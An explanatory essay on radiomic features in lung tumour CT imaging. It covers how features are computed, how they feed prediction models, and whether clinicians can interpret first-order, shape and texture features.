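# Radiomic features in lung tumour imaging: what they measure and whether clinicians can interpret them

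## How a lung scan becomes a set of radiomic features

Radiomics is the practice of computing many measurements from a medical image and using them to predict something about the patient, such as whether a lump in the lung is cancer or how long someone with lung cancer will live. Each measurement, called a radiomic feature, is the output of a fixed, published formula applied to the part of the scan that shows the tumour. Some formulas are as simple as an average, while others count how often a slightly darker point lies beside a slightly brighter one. Researchers also call these features hand-crafted because people wrote the formulas, whereas a neural network learns its features in training.

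Hatt, Krizsan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint EANM/SNMMI guideline on radiomics in nuclear medicine*, trace the term "radiomics" to 2010 and the standard workflow to 2012. Much of the mathematics is older. Haralick's texture measures, now among the most popular features, date from 1973. Early proponents wanted a full description of a tumour's visible character that would reflect processes in the tissue, from cell death and growth down to gene activity. They also hoped to catch patterns that even a trained eye misses. Fewer than ten publications used the keyword in 2014, about 250 in 2018 and almost 2,000 in 2020. Clinical adoption has been slower. Hatt and colleagues point out that most of the promising results come from small groups of past patients at a single hospital, and Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Provost and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Manual of MEDiml*, which documents a new radiomics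 program, still find that few tools have reached clinical practice.

### What a CT scan records

Lung tumours are usually scanned with computed tomography (CT). The scanner sends X-rays through the chest from many directions, and a computer calculates how strongly each small box of tissue absorbs them. Each box is called a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, and is often taller than it is wide. In *Impact of feature selection methods and subgroup factors on prognostic analysis*, Sugai, Kadoya and colleagues (2021) used voxels 0.7 to 1.2 mm across and 2.5 mm tall. Their study, which tried to predict survival in 304 patients after radiotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer, follows the field's usual method almost exactly.

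Each voxel holds a single number, its intensity in Hounsfield units (HU). ICRPaedia's *Hounsfield unit* gives the conversion:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / μ_water

Here μ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly a material weakens the beam. Water has a value of 0 and air −1000. The University of Vermont's *Hounsfield Units* lists soft tissue at +25 to +60 and lung at about −500. Lung has such a low value because a voxel of lung contains both tissue and air, and the scanner records their average. For example, a voxel that is half air and half tissue at +40 has a value of −480. The scale is relative because, as StatPearls explains, X-ray energy, scanner design and reconstruction software all affect the values.

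A solid tumour shows up as a pale patch about 500 HU brighter than the surrounding lung. Differences within the patch are much smaller, often a few tens of HU, and most texture features are based on them.

### How radiologists describe a nodule

Radiologists had terms for describing lung tumours before the word "radiomics" was coined. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) defines a nodule as a circumscribed, typically round opacity no more than 30 mm in average diameter, and anything larger is a mass. Larger nodules are much more likely to be malignant. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* cites a review in which at most 1% of nodules under 5 mm were malignant, compared with 6 to 28% of those between 5 and 10 mm and 64 to 82% of those over 2 cm.

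Nodules also differ in density. A solid nodule has the density of soft tissue throughout. A ground-glass nodule appears as a haze through which vessels and airways remain visible, because the air sacs still contain some air. A part-solid nodule has both solid and hazy areas. In lung adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, the haze generally corresponds to tumour cells spreading along the walls of the air sacs, and the solid part to invasive growth.

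Other descriptors concern the nodule's edge. A lobulated nodule bulges outward in smooth, uneven lobes, often because parts of it grow at different rates. A spiculated nodule sends fine, straight strands into the surrounding lung, and these are often scar tissue that forms in response to an invasive cancer. The radiomics literature calls all these descriptors semantic features. Each links something a person can see to its usual cause in the tissue, and it is fair to hold radiomic features to the same standard.

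Bankier concedes that the labels solid, part-solid and ground-glass have low reproducibility, both between radiologists and when the same radiologist reads a scan twice. Lobulation, another descriptor, occurs in benign nodules as well as malignant ones.

Radiologists use Lung-RADS, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) created in 2014 for lung cancer screening, to decide on follow-up from the descriptors. Under the current version, the ACR's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022), a radiologist gives each scan the category of its most suspicious nodule. An estimated 84% of scans fall into categories 1 and 2, for which the next scan is in a year. The main thresholds for nodules on a first scan are as follows.

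| Category | Solid nodule (mean diameter) | Part-solid nodule | Ground-glass nodule | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | under 6 mm | under 6 mm in total | under 30 mm | scan in 12 months |
| 3 | 6 to under 8 mm | 6 mm or more in total, solid part under 6 mm | 30 mm or more | scan in 6 months |
| 4A | 8 to under 15 mm | solid part 6 to under 8 mm | none | scan in 3 months |
| 4B | 15 mm or more | solid part 8 mm or more | none | further imaging, biopsy or referral |

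Lung-RADS categorises nodules almost entirely by size and density. A radiologist can also raise a category 3 or 4 nodule to category 4X if it has additional suspicious findings, such as a spiculated edge. Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, report that readers agree only moderately on 4X, and suggest that the lack of an illustrated atlas may be one reason. When two readers measure the same nodule by hand, their diameters can differ by about 1.7 mm in either direction, yet Lung-RADS counts an increase of more than 1.5 mm in a year as growth. This variation helps explain why people wanted a computer to do the measuring.

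### From the outline to grey levels

The next step after the scan is segmentation, the outlining of the tumour. In the study by Sugai and colleagues, a radiation oncologist drew every outline by hand. The outline becomes a mask that marks each voxel as inside or outside the tumour, and with few exceptions later steps use only the voxels inside. Every feature therefore depends on a person's judgement of where the tumour ends, and different outlines give different values.

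Software then resamples the image so that neighbouring voxels are the same distance apart in every direction. In the original scans, they are about 1 mm apart within a slice and 2.5 mm apart between slices. The software interpolates the image onto a grid of equal cubes, in this case 1 mm on a side, so the number of voxels equals the volume in cubic millimetres. Using the ACR's conversions from diameter to volume, a 6 mm nodule has about 113 voxels and a 15 mm nodule has 1,767.

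The third preparatory step is discretisation. CT intensities run over thousands of possible values, and in a small tumour an exact pair of neighbouring values, say 31 HU beside 44 HU, may never occur twice. Counting such pairs would be pointless. The software therefore sorts intensities into a few numbered grey levels first. PyRadiomics, the open-source Python package that Sugai and colleagues used, does this with bins of fixed width. PyRadiomics' *Pipeline Modules* gives the rule:

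grey level = floor(X / W) − floor(X_min / W) + 1

X is the voxel's intensity, X_min is the lowest intensity inside the outline, and W is the bin width (25 by default, so 25 HU on a CT scan). "Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, so −2.4 becomes −3. Here are five voxels from an imaginary tumour whose lowest intensity is −60 HU.

| Intensity X (HU) | X / 25 | Rounded down | Grey level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
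| −60 | −2.40 | −3 | 1 |
| −10 | −0.40 | −1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 4 |
| 27 | 1.08 | 1 | 5 |
| 48 | 1.92 | 1 | 5 |

Binning puts the nearly identical voxels at 20 and 27 HU in different levels but those at 27 and 48 HU, three times as far apart, in the same level. Any set of bins separates similar values at its edges, and a different bin width would move the edges and change the features.

A grey level also doesn't correspond to a fixed density, which matters more for anyone interpreting the output. In this tumour, level 4 covers 0 to 25 HU, but in a tumour whose darkest voxel is 10 HU, the same range is level 1. The bin edges are fixed on the Hounsfield scale, but the numbering starts at the bin containing the tumour's darkest voxel. PyRadiomics can also divide each tumour's own range into a fixed number of bins, in which case the width of a level varies from patient to patient too.

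### Two patches

Two small grids are enough to follow the rest of the arithmetic by hand. Each is a 4-by-4 patch of voxels after discretisation. At 1 mm per voxel, it would cover a 4 mm square in one slice of a tumour.

```
Patch A        Patch B

1 1 2 2        1 2 1 3
1 1 2 2        3 1 2 1
1 1 3 3        1 2 1 3
1 1 3 3        3 1 2 1
```

If the darkest voxel in the tumour lies between 0 and 25 HU, level 1 covers 0 to 25 HU, level 2 covers 25 to 50 and level 3 covers 50 to 75. All three ranges are plausible for soft tissue.

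Both patches contain eight 1s, four 2s and four 3s, but Patch A consists of three uniform blocks, while in Patch B no voxel has the same level as the voxel beside, above or below it. A radiologist could easily tell them apart if the contrast were strong enough. A statistic that ignores position has the same value for both patches, so distinguishing them requires texture features, which measure how the levels are arranged.

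### The 107 features

With the mask and the grey levels in hand, feature extraction is just calculation. PyRadiomics computes 107 features by default on a three-dimensional tumour.

| Class | Features | What they summarise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 14 | size and geometry of the outlined tumour |
| First-order | 18 | the distribution of intensities, wherever the voxels lie |
| Grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM) | 24 | which grey levels occur in neighbouring voxels |
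| Grey-level run length matrix (GLRLM) | 16 | straight, unbroken runs of one grey level |
| Grey-level size zone matrix (GLSZM) | 16 | connected zones of one grey level |
| Grey-level dependence matrix (GLDM) | 14 | how many of a voxel's neighbours have a similar level |
| Neighbouring grey tone difference matrix (NGTDM) | 5 | the gap between a voxel and the average of its neighbours |

The last five classes contain the 75 texture features. Shape features come from the mask alone. Most first-order features use the unbinned intensities, but entropy and uniformity use the binned grey levels.

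The PyRadiomics documentation, *Radiomic Features*, gives slightly different totals because it includes features that are off by default. Its 19 first-order features include standard deviation, which is off because it is the square root of variance, another feature in the set. It also defines three more shape features, which are off because they restate sphericity, a measure of how close the tumour is to a ball. Most of the definitions follow those of the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative, an international effort to standardise feature names and formulas.

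Filtering the scan before extraction, for example to emphasise edges, can greatly increase the number of features, because the software recomputes the 93 first-order and texture features on each filtered copy. According to PyRadiomics, the total is typically about 1,500 features per image with a common set of filters. Its home page describes the package as an attempt at a reference standard for radiomic analysis, but says it is "not intended for clinical use."

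### From features to a prediction

A model that used all 107 default features on a few hundred patients would fit a good deal of noise, so researchers first reduce the number of features. Sugai and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The first kept the 23 features that stayed stable both across two scans of the same patients taken fifteen minutes apart and across several physicians' outlines of the same tumours. The second removed one feature from each pair with a correlation of 0.8 or more. This left 28, so about three quarters of the default features were dropped because they largely duplicated others. Applying both tests left nine.

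These are filter methods, in the terms of Wu, Jochems and colleagues (2021), in *Structural and functional radiomics for lung cancer*, because they choose features without reference to the final model. Wrapper methods train many models on different subsets and keep the subset that performs best. Embedded methods select while they train, and the most common of them is the LASSO, a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Sugai and colleagues used a LASSO too, on top of their filters, in a Cox regression, the standard model for survival times. The features that survive make up a radiomic signature, and the patient's score is a weighted sum:

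score = β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + βₙ × featureₙ

The weights β are fitted on the training patients, about 80% of the total, and tested on the rest. The usual measure for survival predictions is the concordance index, or c-index. Among pairs of patients for whom it is clear who died first, it is the share in which the model gave that patient the higher risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Sugai and colleagues reached 0.61 on the test patients with the 28 uncorrelated features, the best of the three sets, and 0.63 after adding eight clinical variables such as age and stage.

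For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a nodule is malignant, the corresponding measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, and it uses the same scale from 0.5 to 1.0. Radiomic models often look better on these questions. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison by Garau and colleagues in which a model built on hand-crafted features reached an AUC of 0.86 on patients from outside the training data, against 0.76 for Lung-RADS. For long-term outcomes, Wu and colleagues write that most studies have found mild or even negative results.

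## The argument that hand-crafted features are interpretable

Advocates of radiomics argue that, besides predicting accurately, its models are understandable to clinicians because people wrote the formulas for the features. Research papers often make this claim in only a phrase. Peltekian, Aktas and colleagues (2025), in *REN*, compute the 107 PyRadiomics features for each lobe of the lung to detect interstitial lung disease, and call them "clinically interpretable measurements". Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiomics—Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification*, call radiomics a "clinically interpretable component" of a system that distinguishes clear cell kidney cancer from other types.

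A deep neural network turns each tumour into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the kidney system. Nobody chose what those numbers measure, and they have no names. The inputs to a radiomic model, by contrast, have names such as "sphericity" and "mean intensity". Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, a review of the field's methods, accordingly credit radiomics with "high feature-level transparency" and describe the interpretability of deep learning as limited.

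Having names is a real advantage, but a clinician needs more than a name. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Every feature has a published formula.
2. A clinician can therefore say what in the image makes a feature's value high.
3. That property of the image means something clinically or biologically.
4. The value comes from that property of the tumour, and not from the tumour's size, the scanner or the outline.
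5. Importance scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, show correctly which features moved it.

The conclusion is that the clinician can check the model's output and will decide better as a result.

In a good case, a radiologist can check a model's explanation against the scan. Suppose a model gives a lung nodule a high risk of malignancy, and the importance scores point mostly to low sphericity. If the nodule's edge is ragged, the explanation fits something radiologists already associate with cancer. If the nodule is round but the outline includes a blood vessel beside it, the radiologist can see that the sphericity value is wrong and discount the prediction. Both checks depend on a person being able to see sphericity.

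### Four senses of "interpretable"

People use "interpretable" to mean at least four things. A feature is transparent if a person can follow its computation, and recognisable if a person can see in the image what makes its value high or low. It has biological meaning if what it measures corresponds to something in the tissue or the course of the disease. It is useful if knowing its value helps someone decide what to do.

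These senses closely follow *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024), which identifies what people want from an interpretable model by examining the tasks that medical imaging serves. The paper adds a fifth element, localisability, which is the ability to locate the evidence in the image. For every radiomic feature, the outline shows that the evidence lies within the tumour, but not where in the tumour.

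Wang and colleagues argue that intensity and texture features have "some notion of recognizability", that size and shape features have a physical meaning, and that many of the formulas are simple enough for a person to follow. They do not credit radiomics with actionability, which is their term for usefulness in making decisions.

Their argument for transparency also concerns the model's inputs, although they define model transparency as some understanding of how the model produces its outputs. Peltekian and colleagues fed their features into XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A reader could follow all 107 formulas and still not know how the trees combined the features. The weighted sum in a radiomic signature is much easier to follow, so transparency depends on the choice of model as well as on the features.

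Tumour diameter is interpretable in all four senses. The computation is a ruler measurement, and anyone can see whether a nodule is large. Its meaning is well established, since larger nodules are much more often malignant, and it is useful because Lung-RADS bases follow-up largely on it. Routine care uses only a few descriptors from radiologists and simple measures such as diameter, according to *Quantifying lung cancer heterogeneity using novel CT features*.

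The run-length feature long run high grey level emphasis is calculated from every straight, unbroken run of voxels at one grey level. The software multiplies the square of the level by the square of the run's length, then averages the results over all runs. Long runs of bright voxels give high values, and a radiologist could plausibly look for such runs. But a single voxel at level 3 contributes 3² × 1² = 9, and a run of three voxels at level 1 also contributes 1² × 3² = 9, so a reader who knows the formula and the value still cannot tell which of the two the tumour contains.

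Gorji, Sanati and colleagues (2025) use this feature to illustrate the problem in *Radiological and Biological Dictionary of Radiomics Features*, a study of breast cancer on MRI. They write that a model might classify a tumour as malignant because the feature's value is high, and that clinicians may struggle to connect that value to a familiar description such as "spiculated margin".

A wavelet filter makes features even harder to interpret. It replaces the scan with several copies, each of which keeps a different combination of fast and slow changes in intensity along the three axes. In a copy that keeps the fast changes along one axis, a high grey level no longer means dense tissue but, roughly, a voxel that stands out from its neighbours in that direction. A run is then a line of voxels that stand out by about the same amount. Every step has a published definition, so the feature is transparent,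 but I know of no word a radiologist would use for the pattern. Lung-RADS has no threshold for it, and it has no established cause in the tissue comparable to the scarring behind many spiculated edges.

A feature can also be complicated to compute but easy to understand. *Reproducible and Interpretable Spiculation Quantification for Lung Cancer Screening* (2018) describes a measure that maps the surface of a nodule onto a sphere without changing its angles, then uses the distortion of area to find the spikes. Few clinicians could follow that geometry, but clinicians would have no trouble understanding the result, because they already look for spikes and the McWilliams model, a standard calculator of lung cancer risk, includes spiculation among its nine variables.

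### Where researchers disagree

Some researchers define radiomic features by how they differ from the terms clinicians use. *How to develop a meaningful radiomic signature for clinical use* separates semantic features from "agnostic" ones, which are "not part of the radiologists' lexicon". *Radiomic Pipelines for Prostate Cancer in External Beam Radiation Therapy* explains that "agnostic" means no prior hypothesis or specific clinical knowledge guides the extraction. Fathi Jouzdani, Taeb and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Interpretable AI in Personalized Medicine* that radiomic biomarkers "often lack clinical interpretability", so they built a dictionary linking radiomic features to Lung-RADS descriptors.

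The disagreement begins with what radiomics is for. Santinha, Pinto dos Santos and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, define it as extracting information that the naked eye cannot perceive. People cannot visually check a pattern they cannot see. A defender can reply that people often see a property without being able to measure it well, which is a good reply for volume or average density but a weaker one for a filtered texture.

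Santinha and colleagues call interpretability a critical barrier to clinical use and distinguish between the families of features. Neha and Shukla do the same. Both papers give expert judgements, not the results of tests on clinicians.

| Family | Number of features | Santinha and colleagues | Neha and Shukla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order | 18 | relatively straightforward | high interpretability |
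| Shape | 14 | relatively straightforward | high interpretability |
| Texture | 75 | harder | moderate interpretability |
| Filtered | about 1,400 with common filters | harder | low interpretability |

The two families that are easier to interpret supply 32 of the 107 default features, but only about 2% of the roughly 1,500 that the software computes with common filters. A general claim that radiomic features are interpretable is therefore mostly about the harder families. Researchers still have a reason to keep the filtered features. Santinha and colleagues cite a comparison across public datasets in which adding them gave predictions as good as or better than those from the original features alone.

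In their kidney study, Liang and colleagues started with 386 features, 279 of them from filtered copies of the scan, and reduced them to 73. They then shuffled each feature's values between patients and ranked the features by how much the AUC fell. Most of the top-ranked features described texture or other aspects of heterogeneity. They conclude that the model relied on "interpretable descriptors of intratumoural heterogeneity", but caution that the features describe the tumour's appearance and are not direct substitutes for a pathologist's findings.

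Such passages rely heavily on the word "heterogeneity". *Towards a survival risk prediction model for metastatic NSCLC patients on durvalumab* likewise reports that low texture heterogeneity was associated with longer survival, although its features came from the whole lung, and the paper calls for more work on what they mean. A pathologist calls a tumour heterogeneous when it contains different kinds of cells or tissue, whereas the software measures variation in grey levels. Santinha and colleagues write that entropy correlates directly with tumour heterogeneity, yet first-order entropy is identical for the blocky Patch A and the scattered Patch B. A clinician who reads "heterogeneous" still doesn't know which of these to look for.

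Gorji and colleagues tried to give features a clinical meaning, but part of their method is circular. For 52 features that their experts had not matched to a descriptor, they took the meaning from the model. If a feature pushed predictions towards triple-negative breast cancer, they gave it the descriptors typical of that cancer, such as a round shape and smooth margins. A feature could therefore be labelled "round" without anyone checking whether tumours with high values are round, and clinicians can't use such labels to check the predictions they came from.

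Gorji and colleagues also point out that SHAP, the usual kind of importance score, identifies the influential features without translating them into clinical terms. Neha and Shukla question whether the scores identify the right features at all. A model keeps whatever features help it rank the patients in the training data, and when many features carry similar information, small chance differences in the sample can determine which ones it keeps. They write that statistical relevance "does not guarantee clinical relevance", and they want researchers to report how often each feature is still selected when the data change and how stable its value is across repeated scans.

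Using fewer features does not settle either doubt. *Radiomic Feature Selection Using Gradient Loss of Deep Neural Network* (2026), a study of lung cancer staging, presents its feature selection method as a promising way to improve interpretability. A model with ten inputs is easier to follow than one with a hundred, but if the ten are wavelet textures, a radiologist still can't find them on the scan.

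### Deep networks with names attached

The contrast with deep networks has also weakened. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) addresses the common complaint that classifiers working directly on a network's unnamed numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers trained a model to convert those numbers into eight attributes that radiologists had defined for lung nodules, and a simple additive classifier then predicted malignancy from the attributes and the nodule's size. A clinician who disagrees with an attribute's value can change it and see the effect on the prediction.

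The inputs to such a model have familiar names, but nobody can follow how the network arrived at them. According to the paper, the model's clinical value depends on whether the predicted attributes faithfully represent what radiologists mean by those names. Radiomic models have the opposite weakness, because it is clear how a wavelet feature is computed but not what it means.

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Discovery and Clinical Validation* (2026) uses radiomic features to explain a deep network. It computes PyRadiomics features on the tumour regions the network marked out, then uses SHAP to describe what drove the predictions, including "texture heterogeneity". This explanation helps only readers who already understand the radiomic features.

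A model that combines radiomic features with a neural network's numbers is harder to interpret than its named radiomic features suggest. The kidney system of Liang and colleagues uses a gate to weight the two, where 0 means all radiomics and 1 means all network. The average was 0.12, and they conclude that radiomics dominated the decision. But when they passed only the radiomic half through the trained model, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.53, close to guessing. The network's half alone reached 0.60. They note that neither half had been trained to work by itself, so the test measures how much the model depends on each half, not how well each could predict on its own. Even so, it shows that the model needed the network's half despite its low average weight.

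### From checking to deciding better

Even if all five premises were true of a model, so that clinicians could check its output, their decisions would not necessarily improve. An explanation based on diameter is clear, but it adds nothing to what a radiologist can already measure with a ruler. A plausible explanation may also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. For example, if a model classifies a benign nodule with a ragged edge as malignant because of its low sphericity, the explanation will match what the radiologist sees and may lead them to make the same mistake.

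Better decisions do not require the premises either. A score that ranks nodules more accurately than Lung-RADS could help a clinician who has no idea how it works. Wang and colleagues make a related point when they treat explainability as a means to other ends, such as trust or ease of use, and not necessarily as valuable in itself.

Santinha and colleagues recommend evaluating a model in two stages. Before clinical use, researchers test whether it can process the images and how accurate it is. In clinical use, they measure its effect on diagnostic reasoning, treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. A model that succeeds at the first stage may still fail at the second. The equivalent test for an explanation is to compare clinicians' decisions on the same cases with and without it.

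## First-order and shape features: brightness and geometry

First-order features summarise the tumour's brightness, and shape features describe its outline. According to premise 2, a clinician who knows a feature's formula can say what in the image makes its value high. If that is true of any features, it should be true of these, which Santinha and colleagues and Neha and Shukla both rate the easiest to interpret.

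### Eighteen summaries of one list

First-order features summarise the intensities of all the voxels in the tumour, ignoring their positions. PyRadiomics computes 18 of these features by default.

| Group | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Location | mean, median, minimum, maximum, 10th percentile, 90th percentile |
| Spread | variance, range, interquartile range, mean absolute deviation, robust mean absolute deviation |
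| Asymmetry and tails | skewness, kurtosis |
| Disorder | entropy, uniformity |
| Energy | energy, total energy, root mean square |

Some of these features overlap. Total energy is energy multiplied by the volume of a voxel, so the two are equal on a grid of 1 mm cubes. Robust mean absolute deviation is mean absolute deviation calculated without the darkest 10% and brightest 10% of voxels.

The formulas below cover the seven features that papers mention most. X is a voxel's intensity in HU, N is the number of voxels, and p is the share of voxels at each grey level. Σ is the sum over all voxels or, for entropy and uniformity, over all grey levels. The constant c is an optional shift, zero by default. The worked values come from Patches A and B, where levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for 10, 35 and 60 HU.

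| Feature | Formula | Patch A | Patch B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Σ X / N | 28.75 | 28.75 |
| Variance | Σ (X − mean)² / N | 430 | 430 |
| Skewness | [Σ (X − mean)³ / N] / variance^1.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Kurtosis | [Σ (X − mean)⁴ / N] / variance² | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Uniformity | Σ p² | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Energy | Σ (X + c)² | 20,100 | 20,100 |

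Half the voxels are at level 1 and a quarter each at levels 2 and 3, so entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the level of a randomly chosen voxel. "Is it level 1?" settles half the cases, and the other half need one more question. Uniformity is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, the chance that two voxels picked at random (with replacement) have the same level.

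Skewness uses each voxel's deviation from the mean raised to the third power, which keeps its sign, so skewness is positive when a minority of voxels are much brighter than the rest and negative when a minority are much darker. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, which are always positive and grow so fast that a voxel ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000 times as much to the sum as a voxel one standard deviation away.

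### Shuffling the voxels

The two patches have identical values because no formula in the table uses a voxel's position. Shuffling a tumour's voxels within its outline would break a solid core into specks, and a radiologist would no longer recognise the tumour, but all 18 values would stay the same. The sixteen voxels of the patches can be arranged in 900,900 ways, all with the same first-order values.

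The international standard contains one small exception, a pair of "local intensity" features that average the voxels within a cubic centimetre around a bright point. Shuffling the voxels would change these features, but PyRadiomics does not include them.

Calcium at the centre of a nodule, in layers or in popcorn-like clumps suggests that the nodule is benign. *Solid Indeterminate Nodules with a Radiological Stability Suggesting Benignity* (Borguezan, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) excluded nodules with these patterns from its collection of hard-to-classify nodules. Because first-order features ignore position, they can show that a nodule contains calcium but not whether the calcium forms one of these patterns.

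### What the values look like in six tumours

The next table applies the formulas to six imaginary tumours, each with random scanner noise with a standard deviation of 25 HU. The grey levels are 25 HU wide. The part-solid tumour's densities fit the measurements in *Part-solid pulmonary nodule phantoms with realistic morphology and densities* (D’hondt, Buytaert and colleagues, 2025). In seven real nodules, average densities were 52 to 256 HU in the solid core and −635 to −375 HU in the surrounding hazy part.

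| Tumour | Tissue | Mean (HU) | 90th percentile (HU) | Standard deviation (HU) | Skewness | Kurtosis | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-glass | all at −420 HU | −420 | −388 | 25 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Part-solid | 80% at −540, 20% at 60 | −420 | 60 | 241 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Solid | all at 40 | 40 | 72 | 25 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Calcified | 98% at 40, 2% at 400 | 47 | 75 | 56 | 4.9 | 32 | 2.2 |
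| Solid with air | 98% at 40, 2% at −320 | 33 | 72 | 56 | −4.9 | 32 | 2.2 |
| Necrotic | 70% at 45, 30% at 15 | 36 | 72 | 29 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The mean differs by 460 HU between the ground-glass tumour and the solid one, and a radiologist would see this difference as haze against solid white. A clinician who reads "mean −420 HU" can correctly conclude that the tumour contains a lot of air.

The part-solid tumour has the same mean, however, but would be managed differently. If both nodules were 15 mm across, the solid core of the part-solid one would be about 8.8 mm wide. Under Lung-RADS, that nodule would be in category 4B, which calls for further imaging, biopsy or referral, and the ground-glass nodule would be in category 2, with another scan in a year. The 90th percentile is the easiest feature for telling them apart. A value of 60 HU means that a tenth of the tumour is at least that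 dense, which is too dense for ground glass. This works only while the core fills more than a tenth of the tumour. In a 15 mm nodule, a 5.5 mm core would fill just 5%, and the 90th percentile would drop to the density of ground glass.

A real ground-glass nodule is less uniform than the imaginary one. *Computed tomographic features of pulmonary pure ground-glass nodule* shows one with a mean of −423 HU and a standard deviation of 147 HU. Two years later, the mean was almost unchanged at −434 HU, but the standard deviation had fallen to 79 HU, a change that someone following only the mean would have missed.

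Within solid tissue, differences in mean density are much harder to see. Kunihiro, Kameda and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative and quantitative CT analyses of the solid component in lung adenocarcinoma*, compared 34 invasive cancers with 20 that were minimally invasive or not yet invasive. The solid part was denser in the invasive group, with a median of 34 HU against 25 HU. That gap is about 4% of the black-to-white range of the soft-tissue display setting, and the groups overlapped heavily. Mean density separated them with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.88 for the diameter of the solid part. The two radiologists also agreed poorly on the minimum density, with an agreement score of 0.27 out of 1, against 0.81 for the maximum. A single voxel of air can change the minimum.

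The sign of the skewness distinguishes the calcified tumour from the one containing air. Skewness gives almost no indication of necrosis in the necrotic tumour, although nearly a third of its tissue is dead. Dead tissue is often only slightly darker than living tumour on a plain scan, and 25 HU of noise hides a 30 HU difference. Without the noise, the skewness would be −0.87. An injected contrast agent would increase the difference, because only living tissue takes it up.

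The outline can also make a tumour's brightness values look skewed. *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016), a reference manual, gives expected values for a real lung cancer so that programmers can check their software. With one set of processing steps, the tumour's median is 46 HU, a normal value for soft tissue, but its mean is only 13 HU and its skewness is −2.5. A tenth of its voxels are below −129 HU, so they must contain air, either from lung at the edge of the outline or from air spaces inside it. Another set of steps, which keeps voxels as dark as −939 HU, lowers the mean to −49 HU but the median only to 40 HU. A clinician who relied on that mean would conclude that the tumour was less dense than water, when most of it is ordinary soft tissue.

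### Kurtosis

Kurtosis is hard to picture, and the literature describes it inconsistently. Zwanenburg and colleagues call it a measure of peakedness, the sharpness of the intensity histogram's peak. PyRadiomics' documentation uses the same word, but describes high kurtosis as more of the distribution lying towards the tails and low kurtosis as a spike near the mean. *Radiomics*, a paper on lung adenocarcinoma, describes it as measuring the histogram's peak value.

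Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis has almost nothing to do with the peak and can only be read unambiguously as a measure of the tails, meaning outliers. In the table of imaginary tumours, the calcified tumour and the tumour with air both have a kurtosis of 32 because 2% of their voxels are far from the rest, and fourth powers don't distinguish bright outliers from dark ones. An outline that accidentally included a sliver of lung would also raise the kurtosis.

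Kurtosis can also fall and then rise as a tumour becomes more solid. If a tumour contains only haze and solid tissue, and noise is ignored, its kurtosis is 48 when 2% of it is solid, 8.1 at 10% and 3.25 at 20%. At 50% it reaches 1, the lowest possible value, as *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* explains for any distribution with two equally likely values. It then rises, so a tumour that is 90% solid has the same kurtosis as one that is 10% solid. The half-solid tumour also contradicts PyRadiomics' account of low kurtosis, since it has no voxels near its mean.

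At 20% solid, the kurtosis is almost the same as that of pure noise, which is 3, so kurtosis can't separate the part-solid tumour from the ground-glass one in the table, although the two look very different on a scan. Kurtosis values also depend on the software. The international standard subtracts 3 so that a bell curve scores 0, but some software does not, so the same tumour could have a kurtosis of 3.2 in one paper and 0.2 in another.

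Some evidence suggests that kurtosis has modest value for predicting malignancy. Borguezan and colleagues compared 50 solid nodules that had been stable for at least three years with 50 malignant ones. Mean kurtosis was higher in the malignant nodules (5.9 against 3.4), and it distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.71. They describe kurtosis as peakedness, link high values to outliers, and call it a marker of blood vessel growth, though the study did not measure blood vessels. They also sorted the histograms by eye into peaks and plateaus, which classified 79% of the nodules correctly. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the scans themselves, because some of the malignant nodules' scans came from a public archive.

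Kamiya, Murayama and colleagues (2014) published an erratum to a similar study because a table had swapped the kurtosis values of malignant and benign nodules. The correct means were 1.10 for malignant nodules and 0.42 for benign ones, each with a standard deviation of almost 1.8. Most radiologists would have noticed a table that reported benign nodules as larger than malignant ones, but they have no comparable expectation about kurtosis. *Quantitative CT Analysis of Pulmonary Ground-Glass Opacity Nodules* found that neither skewness nor kurtosis remained a significant sign of invasion once the analysis included other variables.

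### Entropy and energy

Entropy and uniformity depend on how many grey levels a tumour has and how evenly the voxels are spread among them, not on how far apart the levels are or where the voxels lie. Patches A and B contain only soft tissue, between 10 and 60 HU, and have an entropy of 1.5 bits and a uniformity of 0.375. A tumour that was half haze at −540 HU, a quarter soft tissue at 60 HU and a quarter calcium at 400 HU would have the same values. PyRadiomics' documentation associates high uniformity with a smaller range of intensities, but here the uniformity is the same for ranges of 50 HU and 940 HU.

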